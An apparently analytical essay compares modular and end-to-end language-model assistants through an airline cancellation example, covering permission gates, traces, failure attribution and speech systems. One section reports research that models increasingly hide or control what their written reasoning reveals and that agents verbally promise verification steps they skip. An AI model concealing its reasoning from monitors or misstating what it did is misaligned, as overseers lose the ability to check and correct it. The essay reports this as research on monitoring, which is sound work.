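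The paper tested this with GPT-4o mini on six sets of coding, mathematics and question-answering tasks. When the paper's own method, OneFlow, designed the team, the single model scored within one percentage point of the team on all six. When an earlier method, AFlow, designed the team, the single model scored lower on four of the six, by up to 3.7 points. The single model also matched the teams on a travel-planning benchmark. None of these tests required the assistant to enforce a customer's written policy, so they are weaker evidence about the Director's job than about dividing up a reasoning task.

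The expected saving comes from the KV cache, in which the software that runs a model keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed. A single continuing conversation needs to process only the new text at each step. Separate agents may each process the same history again. With $L_t$ for the length of the text an agent reads at step $t$, $\Delta L_t$ for the new part and $g_t$ for the cost of writing the output, the costs are roughly:

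$$C_{\text{team}} \propto \sum_t (L_t + g_t), \qquad C_{\text{single}} \propto \sum_t (\Delta L_t + g_t)$$

By the paper's figures, using one conversation lowered the total cost of the six sets of tasks by 20% for OneFlow's teams and 35% for AFlow's. These are estimates that assume ideal reuse of the cache, because the researchers couldn't control a commercial model's cache. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, the average time per task changed little, falling from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds for AFlow and rising from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds for OneFlow. The single conversation accumulated more text, which offset some of the benefit of the cache.

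Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why splitting up a task can also make the answers worse. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single model can see, and $M$ the messages that other agents write from $C$. Information theory then gives:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much information one thing gives about another. The agents' messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they were written from, and they may leave some out. Tran and Kiela compared one model with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving each design the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and the teams averaged between 31.0% and 38.0%. With 100 tokens, four of the five kinds of team did better than the plain single model, but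 Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning.

A record written from the conversation can still improve results, as it did in NOD, because the inequality concerns what an ideal reader could learn from the text, and real models miss details in long conversations. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a model can't make good use of its context. NOD's Operator reads the recent conversation as well as the record, so it may pick up something the Navigator left out.

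Keeping NOD's record takes extra computation because the Navigator rewrites all of it every turn. With the 14-billion-parameter model in retail, the number of turns rose from 1,216 for the model alone to 1,336 with NOD, and the Director ran 249 times. If the Navigator and Operator each ran once per turn, NOD made about 2,900 model calls, 2.4 times as many as the model alone. Only about 9% of NOD's calls went to the expensive Director.

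### Roles, models and access rights

An assistant needs a role for keeping the state record, but that role doesn't need a separate model. In NOD, the same small model kept the record and chose the actions, and it completed more tasks than it did alone. The role-playing experiments suggest that one conversation might be enough for both jobs, although nobody has tested this with NOD. A developer who tries it should have code store each version of the record separately, so that engineers can still inspect and test it.

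Review is a better reason to use different models, at least when the assistant's own model is weak. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-5.1 as its Director completed 64.3% of retail tasks and 52.0% of airline tasks, while GPT-5.1 alone completed 60.8% and 52.0%. An operator could therefore match GPT-5.1's results while using it only to review write actions. The Director was both different and stronger, so these tests can't show whether a different model also helps by making different mistakes.

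Limiting what an agent can do requires separate access rights. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that authority should only shrink as one agent delegates to another. If $C_i$ is the set of actions that the $i$-th member of the chain may take, the last member's authority is:

$$A_n = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

Suppose a customer may view and cancel their own bookings, the airline's assistant may view and cancel any booking, and a lookup agent may only view them. When the customer's request passes through the assistant to the lookup agent, that agent can view this customer's bookings and nothing else. The limits held in every test of the program that computes these permissions, but Tallam has not yet evaluated the full design with working agents.

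Code has to enforce this limit by giving each call its own tools and its own text, though the same model can handle all the calls. If the model is only told that it is now the lookup agent, it can still call the cancellation tool if that tool is available, and anything an earlier role read is still in the conversation. The code should also accept the Director's approval only from the call that carried out the review. If it accepts any text containing "pass", the Operator could write the approval itself.

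So an airline could have one model keep the record, talk to the Denver customer and propose the cancellation, while only the code that checks the policy has the credentials to change a booking. It could add a reviewer for questions the code can't decide, such as whether the insurance covers caring for a sick parent.

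## Explaining behaviour and finding faults

### A trace of the Denver conversation

If the airline builds its assistant this way, it can store what each part received and produced. Suppose the model believes the Denver customer, gets a yes to the cancellation and tries to carry it out. A shortened trace might contain:

| Step | Entry | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands: cancel a flight, destination Denver, date Friday, insurance claimed | Model |
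| 2 | State: insurance claimed = yes, insurance verified = unknown | Code |
| 3 | Booking D4X9: economy, three weeks old, flight still running, insured = no | Code |
| 4 | State: insurance verified = no | Code |
| 5 | Proposed call: `cancel_reservation("D4X9")` | Model |
| 6 | Gate: deny, because none of the four grounds for cancelling applies | Code |
| 7 | Reply to the customer | Model |

An engineer can see from step 1 that the model understood the request, and from steps 2 and 4 that the code kept the customer's claim apart from the airline's own record. The mistake is in step 5, and the rule that stopped it is in step 6. But the engineer can't tell why the model proposed the cancellation. It may have ignored the booking record, or read it correctly and misapplied the policy.

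The assistant could tell the customer, "I can't cancel this ticket. It's an economy ticket bought three weeks ago, the flight is still running, and the booking shows no insurance. If you bought insurance under another reservation, could you send me that reservation's number?" Each fact comes from step 3, and the refusal comes from step 6. But a model words the reply, so it could add something false, such as that the insurance has expired. A developer can prevent this by having code insert the reasons into a template.

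A single model with the same gate would also leave most of this trace, including the lookup, the proposed call and the refusal. The trace would lack the commands and state entries, so the engineer would have less evidence of how the model had interpreted the message.

### Changing the insurance entry

If the explanation is correct, the gate would have allowed the cancellation had the ticket been insured and the insurance covered the customer's reason. An engineer can test this on a copy of the system. If the reason is illness, for example, which the policy covers, the engineer changes only "insured" to "yes" in the copied booking and sends the same call to the gate, which should now allow it.

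Two further changes help show which entry matters. If the engineer changes only the customer's claim, the gate should still refuse. If it doesn't, it is reading the wrong entry. Changing only the state entry from step 4 should also make no difference, because the gate rereads the booking just before any cancellation. The gate always gives the same answer for the same input, so one run of each test is enough.

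The model's proposal in step 5 takes more work to test, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The engineer could run that step 100 times with the customer's remark about insurance and 100 times without it. If the model proposed the cancellation 60 times with the remark and 5 times without it, the engineer would know that the remark influenced the model, but not how it led the model to propose a cancellation that its instructions forbid.

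### Records, stated reasons and internal causes

People use "explanation" for three things that can conflict: a record of what passed between the parts, a reason the model generates in words, and whatever inside the model caused the behaviour.

When code carries out a step, a record of the rule and facts it used fully explains the result, because anyone can apply the same rule to the same facts and get the same result. When a language model carries out a step, the record contains only the model's input and output. Splitting one model's work among five agents produces more of these records, but they still don't explain why each agent produced its output.

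Records are useful for checking a model's words against its actions, because its replies alone can make it seem far more careful than it was. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) tested four small Qwen3 models as customer-service agents. When a customer wanted to change an address, the agent had to call a verification tool before the tool that made the change. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, asked the customer for verification in every conversation but made the right sequence of calls in only 56%. The smallest asked in 82% and made the right sequence of calls in 1%.

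A model can also state its reasons. If the airline asks it afterwards why it tried to cancel the ticket, the model writes a new answer based on the transcript, and that answer may have little to do with what happened inside the network. Reasoning that the model writes before it acts is better evidence, because the model can use that text when it chooses the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes such reasoning as an opportunity for safety, since people can check it for signs of bad intentions, but warns that the method is imperfect and fragile.

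An end-to-end model may have an advantage here, because its written reasoning can connect the customer's message to the action in one place and can include considerations that have no slot. If the model wrote "The customer has insurance, so the fourth ground applies" just before step 5, the engineer would immediately have a likely answer to the question that the trace leaves open. A modular assistant can store such reasoning too, but its developer may have given each model call only part of the conversation.

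A stated reason still needs testing, since the models in Zhu and Yuan's experiments could usually state the instruction they had just broken. The engineer can remove the customer's claim and rerun the step. If the model proposes the cancellation just as often, the stated reason was probably not the real one, or at least not the only one.

Written reasoning would be most misleading if models could shape it to suit a reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that models were bad at this. But OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly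 solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to.

To find the cause inside the model, researchers can go beyond readouts like Dokme and Heck's and change the numbers the network computes. The toolkit that Burdisso and colleagues built does this with a direction, a pattern of numbers that goes with some behaviour such as refusing a request. If $x$ is the list of numbers at one layer of the network and $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the toolkit can remove the pattern:

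$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

The term $\hat{r}^{\top} x$ measures how strongly the pattern is present, and the subtraction removes that amount. The toolkit can also add the pattern where it was absent. If the model stops refusing when the pattern is removed and refuses harmless requests when it is added, the pattern helps cause refusal.

This works on an end-to-end model as well as on a model inside a pipeline, and it can find causes that don't appear in the messages between parts. Like readouts, it requires access to the network, and the results so far are coarse. The airline could know that a pattern affects refusals in general and still not know why its model accepted this customer's claim.

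### The decisive error

Advocates of separate parts usually claim only that a trace makes it easy to find the part responsible for a failure, not that it fully explains the assistant's behaviour. Researchers call finding the responsible part "failure attribution" and have built several benchmarks for it, mostly from systems in which several language models work together.

A failed run often contains many mistakes, and some of them don't matter because a later step corrects them. Researchers therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. As *ReCast* (2026) describes the test, one keeps everything before the step, replaces the action with a correct one and lets the system continue from there. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula.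 With slightly simplified notation:

$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}$$

Here $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ is the run with step $i$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The decisive error is step $i^*$, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose an assistant without a gate cancels the Denver ticket. At step 2 it stored the customer's claim as a verified fact, at step 5 it proposed the cancellation, and at step 6 a reviewer model approved it. Correcting any one of these errors would have prevented the cancellation, so the decisive error is the earliest one, at step 2.

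Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later part was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they hold that part responsible, which in this case is the reviewer. Blaming a single part can be too simple, since the airline would probably want to fix both the state record and the reviewer.

Sometimes no single correction would fix a failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the missing character in a short program. One agent retrieved incomplete definitions of the programming language, another passed them on unchecked, and a third made up an answer from them. Correcting either of the first two mistakes would have helped but not fully solved the problem. In such cases, the researchers choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure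 most, which here was the made-up answer.

The definition also assumes that a rerun's outcome changes only because of the correction. If an assistant wrongly cancels the ticket in 3 runs out of 10, rerunning it from any step will usually produce a good outcome even without a correction. A fair test has to compare several corrected reruns with several unchanged ones.

### How often methods find it

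Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can find the decisive error. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer often needs several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one failed run, so an automatic method could save a lot of work.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step. They gave a language model the full trace and let it look up whatever it needed. A second version could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

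Several newer methods organise the search in other ways:

- Wang and colleagues have a model draw a graph of which steps depended on which, then estimate how correcting each suspect would change the result.
- Liao and colleagues follow the error backwards from the wrong answer and also look for loops in which agents keep repeating themselves. A model then judges which correction would have rescued the run.
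- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final result and work back through the handoffs between agents, and through names and numbers that recur in different steps.
- Jiang and colleagues train a specialised network on labelled traces.

The older of the benchmarks they use, Who&When, has 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled automatically, and these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from a system that people designed and average 51.6 steps. LongRCA has 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps. The table shows how often each method identified the right agent and the right step.

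| Method | Failed runs | Given the correct answer to the task? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | Their own, 220 | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Their own, 220 | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | Who&When, designed system | Yes | Not reported | 20.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | Who&When, assembled teams | Yes | Not reported | 44.8% |
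| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, designed system | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, assembled teams | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, trained network | TracerTraj | No | 81.0% | 63.3% |

These figures are well above chance. On the designed system in Who&When, random guessing identifies the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time. But with most of these methods, an engineer would look at the wrong step more often than the right one.

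Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because it is a less precise answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If one model does nearly everything in the airline's assistant, the engineer learns almost nothing from knowing that model was at fault.

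A stronger model alone doesn't seem to be enough. With Luo and colleagues' method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 85 of the 184 Who&When runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash found it in 86. Training helps more, at least on traces like those in the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without special training found the right step in 32.7% of TracerTraj runs, about half as often as the trained network. An airline that labelled its own failures might get a similar benefit.

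Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Experts working with Chen and colleagues first labelled the runs independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Since experts with the full trace disagreed this much, no method can be expected to match the labels perfectly, and there may not always be one right answer about which step caused a failure.

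### What to store in a trace

Many systems record only what each agent produced. Chen and colleagues measured what this leaves out by removing parts of their traces:

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the improvement in finding the step, from 17% to 30%, as a relative gain of 76%. The inputs made the biggest difference. In the Denver case, a trace of outputs alone would contain the proposed cancellation but not the input the model received. If the booking record was missing from that input, the developer has to fix the code that assembles it. If the record was there and the model did not use it, the developer has to change the instructions or the model. The developer should store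 the exact text that each model call received, along with the version of the instructions and the tools available.

Even with a complete trace, a mistake is hard to find when its effects appear much later. In one of the three systems, the method found the right step 52% of the time when the decisive error came in the last third of the run, 19% when it came in the middle third and 8% when it came in the first. A wrong entry in the conversation state is often an early error, because it has no visible effect until a later part uses it.

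### Whether separate parts make faults easier to find

Most of these experiments can't show whether dividing work among agents makes faults easier to find, because they include only systems with several agents. Chen and colleagues' benchmark is an exception, because one of its three systems is a single agent that edits software. The experts labelled that agent's planning, coordination and tool use as separate functions. With full traces, the method found the right step in 29.6% of the single agent's failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two systems with several agents. It named the right component in 63.6%, compared with about 67% for the other two. The systems did different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives little reason to think that dividing the work helps.

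Handoffs leave clues that help an investigator work through a long record. Luo and colleagues tested a method that uses handoffs and recurring details to select and organise the steps in a trace. They compared it with giving the same model the whole trace and the same instructions. On Who&When, the method raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 37.0% to 44.6%. On LongRCA, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 21.8%, and the method used less than half as many tokens. These results don't show that the same task would have been harder to investigate if one model had done it.

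The format in which agents pass work to each other may matter more than the number of agents. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. The study used 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and general reasoning, and eight ways of assigning three models to the roles. In a simple version, each agent received the question and the current answer and returned a new one-letter answer. In the structured version, agents had defined roles and passed on validated output in a consistent format.

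The structured version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 combinations of models and question sets, less accurate in 5 and equal in 2. The largest gain was 36 percentage points, for a Claude model in all three roles on programming questions, and no loss exceeded 2.3 points. Keeping records can't by itself change an answer, so the gains must come from the roles, the format or the checks, but the study doesn't separate their effects. The pipelines barely improved on the best single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 92.4%, 99.2% and 84.5% on the three question sets, and the structured pipeline with three Gemini calls scored 93.5%, 99.2% and 85.2%. The structured pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model.

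Every question in this study had a known answer, so code could trace each failure to an agent. It compared each agent's answer with the correct one and looked for the earliest mistake that no later agent had corrected. It attributed the failure to the executor if the planner was right but the executor and critic were wrong, and to the planner if all three were wrong.

Barrak concludes that most failures begin with the planner, but this partly follows from the rule used to assign failures. When a question is too hard for all three models, the failure is attributed to the planner only because the planner answers first. The rule also doesn't test whether a correct plan would have led to a correct final answer, so the step it identifies can be different from the decisive error.

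The airline could use the same approach in tests. For a practice version of the Denver conversation, a developer can write down the correct commands in advance, as in Rasa's tests of understanding, and add the correct state and decision. Code can then find the first part whose output differs, without using a model as a judge. To check that this difference caused the failure, the developer substitutes the correct output and reruns the later steps. Defined parts help most here, because an end-to-end model produces little besides its tool calls to compare.

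In a live conversation, nobody has written down the correct outputs. Code can detect some faults, such as a state entry that contradicts the booking record, but someone has to read the conversation to find a misunderstood request. An automatic method could suggest where to start, though Luo and colleagues say they haven't yet tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies would make the failed runs succeed.

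## Separate parts against end-to-end models

Separate parts make faults easier to find, but this is less useful if dividing the work causes more faults, as researchers who favour end-to-end models argue. Like Qin and colleagues, they criticise the separate training of the parts and the way errors pass from one part to the next. They also object that each interface discards information that a later part could have used. Hand-built structure also becomes outdated, because it often works around weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

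### How errors multiply

Suppose an assistant has four parts, for understanding, state tracking, action selection and replies, and each is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all four are right in one turn is:

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

If nobody ever repairs an error, the chance of getting through five turns without one is:

$$0.95^{4 \times 5} = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

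Four parts that each look reliable would therefore fail in almost two thirds of five-turn conversations. A single model avoids the handoffs within a turn, but its errors still add up across turns. If it gets 81% of turns right, it will also complete only about 36% of these conversations. By this calculation, the single model does better only if it gets more turns right than the four parts working together.

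The parts' errors are rarely independent. They tend to cluster on difficult messages, so fewer turns fail than if the errors were independent. If all four parts failed on the same 5% of turns, the assistant would get 95% of turns right and complete 77% of five-turn conversations. But errors can also cause further errors. A state tracker that is right 95% of the time when it receives correct commands will do worse when the commands are wrong.

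Repair changes the result even more. Let $q$ be the share of turns that the assistant initially gets right, and $r$ the share of the other turns that it or the customer puts right. The chance of getting through $n$ turns is then:

$$\big(q + (1-q)\,r\big)^n$$

If each of five turns succeeds with probability $q = 0.95^4$, repairing half of the faulty turns raises the chance that the whole conversation succeeds from 36% to 61%, and repairing four fifths raises it to 83%. For example, if the airline's assistant records Thursday instead of Friday, it can read the flight details back and let the Denver customer correct the day. An end-to-end model can do this too, but code has fewer intermediate outputs to check.

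### Sixteen assistants from 2020

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared whole assistants instead of single parts. They built 16 assistants from the best models available in early 2020 and had each help 1,000 simulated tourists. A task succeeded if, within 20 turns, the assistant answered all the tourist's questions and offered something that met every requirement.

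| Design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best pipeline: trained understanding, coded state tracking and action selection, stored replies | 80.9% |
| Same pipeline with trained action selection | 54.1% |
| Same pipeline with a trained reply generator | 43.0% |
| One model for understanding and state tracking (best of four) | 27.8% |
| One model for action selection and replies (best of three) | 47.7% |
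| Better end-to-end model | 48.5% |
| Other end-to-end model | 11.8% |

The best pipeline also handled complicated requests better. Its success rate fell from 87% when a task involved one subject, such as trains, to 69% when it involved three. The better end-to-end model's rate fell from 65% to 12%. When 100 people tried each of five assistants, the pipeline completed 62% of their tasks and the better end-to-end model completed 23%.

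The pipeline completed more conversations than its error rate, compounded over every turn, would predict. Its understanding part had an F1 score of about 86%. If that had meant a fatal mistake in 14% of turns, the pipeline would have completed only about 37% of its conversations, which averaged 6.8 turns. The comparison is rough, because F1 doesn't measure the share of turns without a mistake, but many of the errors must have been harmless or repairable.

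The study does support the objection that interfaces lose information. The models that combined understanding with state tracking passed on only slots and their values. If a tourist wanted to confirm the time of a booking, no slot could hold that request, so the code that chose actions never received it. When the researchers combined one of these trackers with a model that reread the tourist's message before replying, success rose from 27.8% to 40.4%. The best pipeline avoided this problem by passing on the tourist's intent along with the values.

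Scores for single parts often failed to predict how well the whole assistant would work. One state tracker had a slightly higher joint goal accuracy than another (48.6% against 46.7%), but the assistant that used it completed fewer tasks (22.4% against 27.8%). The trained reply generator's sentences were much closer to the reference replies than the stored sentences were, but using it nearly halved the number of tasks completed. A developer who improves a part's score therefore still has to test the whole assistant.

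The evidence against end-to-end models is weaker than the gap suggests. Both models that Takanobu and colleagues call end-to-end wrote out a conversation state before replying, and the better one also wrote out its actions, so neither shows how a model with no required intermediate output would perform. The researchers think writing out actions helped the better model, which they say behaves like a pipeline. All the trained parts also learned from only about 10,000 conversations, and handwritten rules have a considerable advantage with so little data.

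### What pretrained language models changed

A language model pretrained on general text needs fewer examples of the task itself. According to *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, the traditional pipeline needed large collections of labelled conversations for each new subject. Developers could adapt models such as GPT-2 and T5 with relatively little labelled data.

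Qin and colleagues collected published results on the same tourist conversations. Among systems that trained all their parts together, the best one without a pretrained language model had a success rate of 81.8%, and the best one with such a model reached 88.0%. These figures come from easier tests than the pipeline's 80.9%. The tests usually supply the correct conversation up to each turn, so a model's earlier mistakes don't affect later turns. In the 2020 study, the better end-to-end model's score fell from 60.4% in such a test to 48.5% when it held whole conversations, and the other's fell from 45.3% to 11.8%.

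The systems in this comparison still produced a readable state, which they used to search the database. They show that parts can benefit from training together, as advocates of end-to-end models argued, without giving up that state.

In 2024, Xu, Mao and colleagues proposed dropping the separate parts altogether. *DarwinTOD* (2026) describes their system, AutoTOD, as a language model that is given a description of the task and determines when to call outside services and what to reply. It needs no training on example conversations. Most assistants that researchers now test as "the model alone" have essentially this design.

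Some later systems kept control in a single model, but even researchers who accepted that a language model could do the whole job often put some structure back. AgentTOD let its single model make several calls to outside services in one turn. ProTOD added a two-stage planner. *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems via Prompt Chaining* (2025) used AutoTOD as the baseline for evaluating a system that splits the work into a chain of prompts and gives the model detailed feedback.

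In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) tested how closely a single model with tools behaves like a human expert. They gave the model a real conversation up to some point, asked for the next reply, and compared it with what the expert did. This avoids the errors of a simulated customer, but it can't show whether the model would have recovered from its own mistakes.

The study compared models with experts on written tourist conversations, longer spoken ones, and 53 real customer-support calls that averaged 120 turns. The models differed more from the experts as the tasks became more complex (a correlation of 0.963). On the support calls, GPT-4o's choice of tools matched the experts' with an F1 score of only 0.139. It called tools too often and frequently chose the wrong ones. Reducing the differences in behaviour improved the models' performance by 24.3% on average.

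These findings show that the task is still difficult without separate parts, but they don't show that a pipeline would have done better, because Baidya and colleagues didn't test one. An assistant can also differ from an expert without being wrong. On the support calls, a GPT-4o classifier inferred from the transcript which tools the expert had used, and its F1 score in a validation test was 0.748. The models date from 2024, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

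A fair comparison would use one current model, give it the same tools and information in both designs, and count completed tasks and broken rules. The experiments with state machines and with teams of agents come closest to this, and their results depended on the quality of the code and the kind of task. None of them shows a general advantage for either design.

### Speech

Speech allows a second comparison, because developers have built both designs with modern models. Suppose the Denver customer phones the airline instead of typing. In the traditional design, called a cascade, a recogniser turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) points out that separate services may still run the model's tools, so even this design is rarely a single part.

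#### Delay

Cascades have a reputation for being slow. In a test of tool calls reported in *Voice Agents*, a single model that handled speech, planning and calls scored 85.56% with a delay of 0.648 seconds. A cascade scored 91.33% but took 2.77 seconds, more than four times as long.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) gives a less favourable result for the cascade. It compared five speech-to-speech models with a cascade built from OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, GPT-4o and a synthesiser, using recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves. The cascade completed 45% of the tasks, with a latency of 10.12 seconds. *Voice Agents* cites a completion rate of 60% that seems to come from this benchmark. If so, at least one of the speech-to-speech models was both more accurate than the cascade and capable of more natural timing. This result can't be generalised to all cascades, because the benchmark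 tested only one and it used an old language model.

Much of the delay in a cascade comes from each part waiting for the previous one to finish. *X-Talk* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade whose parts work at the same time. The recogniser produces text while the user is still talking, and the synthesiser starts speaking as soon as the language model has written its first sentence. With the default parts, the delay was between 0.27 and 0.61 seconds for speech lasting from 5 seconds to a minute. When the same recogniser started only after the speech ended, the delay reached 3.8 seconds for a minute of speech.

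The measurements leave out the half second of silence the system waits for before deciding the user has finished. Adding it gives delays of about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds, which can exceed the paper's claim of under a second but are still far below 10 seconds. The delay also depends heavily on the choice of parts, since changing the synthesiser alone could add more than a second.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* avoids this kind of omission by measuring the delay that a caller would hear. In this 2026 study, a program played the same 47 recordings to two cascades and to OpenAI's speech-to-speech model GPT-Live, with 77 calls to each. The software that ran the cascades underestimated the caller's wait by 9% for one and 22% for the other.

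A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in all three designs, more than the difference in time between any two of them. For an assistant that has to look things up, a faster tool may therefore help callers more than a different design.

A cascade can also start a slow lookup while the user is still speaking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a set of rules that reads the transcript as it grows and predicts which lookup the language model will need. If the prediction is wrong, the model requests the lookup it needs in the usual way.

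This is reasonable for reading the Denver booking but not for cancelling it, because the caller may be about to say "actually, no". *Voice Agents* uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation starts to have consequences. It recommends treating the end of speech and the decision to act as separate events. An assistant can stop talking as soon as a caller interrupts, but it needs another mechanism to withdraw an action it has already prepared.

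#### Tone and lost detail

A transcript leaves out the caller's tone. If the airline's assistant asks whether to cancel and the caller answers "great, just great" in an annoyed voice, a language model that reads only the text may take this as a yes. A speech-to-speech model at least receives the tone as input.

The X-Talk cascade tries to recover this information with additional models. One labels the speaker's emotion, another identifies the speaker, and a third describes the sounds of the last 15 seconds. The system passes their output to the language model as text. But the designers have to decide in advance which features of the sound to describe. Liu and colleagues measured how quickly their system replied, but their experiments don't show how often the emotion labels were right or whether they improved the replies.

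End-to-end speech models receive the sound of the user's voice, but Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that current ones still make too little use of tone. *From Text to Voice* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each design loses when users speak instead of type. It runs the same tool-calling tasks with typed text, with audio sent directly to a speech model, and with audio that first goes through a recogniser. If the scores were 80, 70 and 74, for example, the direct model would lose 10 points and the cascade 6. The method uses synthetic speech, so it can measure misheard words better than missed emotions.

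Another difficulty is that people on the phone say "mm-hm" to show they are listening, and an assistant that treats this as a new message will stop mid-sentence. The Spanish negotiation study concludes that cascades need safeguards for these sounds and for spoken amounts. X-Talk ignores any sound shorter than half a second and any transcript that contains only filler words. The first rule could discard a caller's quick "no", but a developer can find and change it, which would be much harder if a neural network had learned the same behavior.

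#### What a developer can inspect

In a cascade, the transcript is the actual input to the language model. If the assistant cancelled the wrong flight, an engineer can check the transcript to see whether the recogniser wrote "Denver" or something else. Code can also correct the text before the model receives it, for instance by fixing the spelling of a city.

A developer can run a separate recogniser alongside a speech-to-speech model to get a transcript, but the two may recognise different words. The transcript could contain "Friday" when the speech model acted on "Thursday". It would still be a useful record of the call, but not evidence of what caused the action. Some speech models generate text as they run. *Voice Agents* says this gives some additional visibility but doesn't reveal the whole path to an action.

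Permissions are less of a problem, because a gate can check a speech-to-speech model's tool calls in the usual way. *Voice Agents* recommends an explicit authorisation step for actions with consequences, even when a single model listens, reasons and speaks.

Companies offer both designs. Liu and colleagues list Google Assistant, Alexa and the 2025 version of Siri as examples of cascaded products. *VAmoS Bench* names OpenAI Realtime and Gemini Live as speech-to-speech services, and says that cascades often make individual parts easier to control or replace. A common compromise uses a fast front end to handle the timing of the conversation and a slower back end to reason and call tools.

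### What Apple changed in Siri

Apple's redesign of Siri looks at first like strong evidence from industry for end-to-end models. In 2024 the company announced an assistant that could use personal information and act inside apps, but did not deliver it on time. In June 2025 its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple had planned two versions of the architecture. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, Apple used the first for its demonstrations but needed the second for a complete product. Apple called the second a "deeper end-to-end" architecture.

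Apple disclosed little about what that meant. A year later, Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, gave slightly more detail. He said the earlier version had worked but had only added features step by step to the original Siri (Schwarzenbach, 2026, *Alles neu*). He said Apple then "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

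Apple (2026) announced the result, Siri AI, in June, and released it with iOS 27 in September. It still has separate parts. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* describes the sequence that Apple explained to reporters:

1. A speech recogniser turns the request into text.
2. A part called the System Orchestrator builds a prompt from the text.
3. The system decides whether a model on the device or a larger one on a server should handle the request.
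4. The chosen model processes the prompt.

The orchestrator also connects the request to an index of the user's personal content and to a "toolbox" of actions inside apps. Apple lists five models in the family behind these features. Two run on the device and three on servers, including one for images and one for demanding work such as complex reasoning and using tools. According to a question in one of Apple's developer sessions, apps can't call each other's actions directly and have to go through Siri or Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. Requiring this route would give Apple a convenient place to check permissions, but it doesn't show what Apple checks there.

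Apple's "end-to-end" therefore can't mean that one model does everything. It may mean that all requests now follow one path, whereas the earlier version attached new abilities to an old system. If so, the first version's failure is evidence against adding a language model to a structure designed for something else, and much weaker evidence against separate parts in general.

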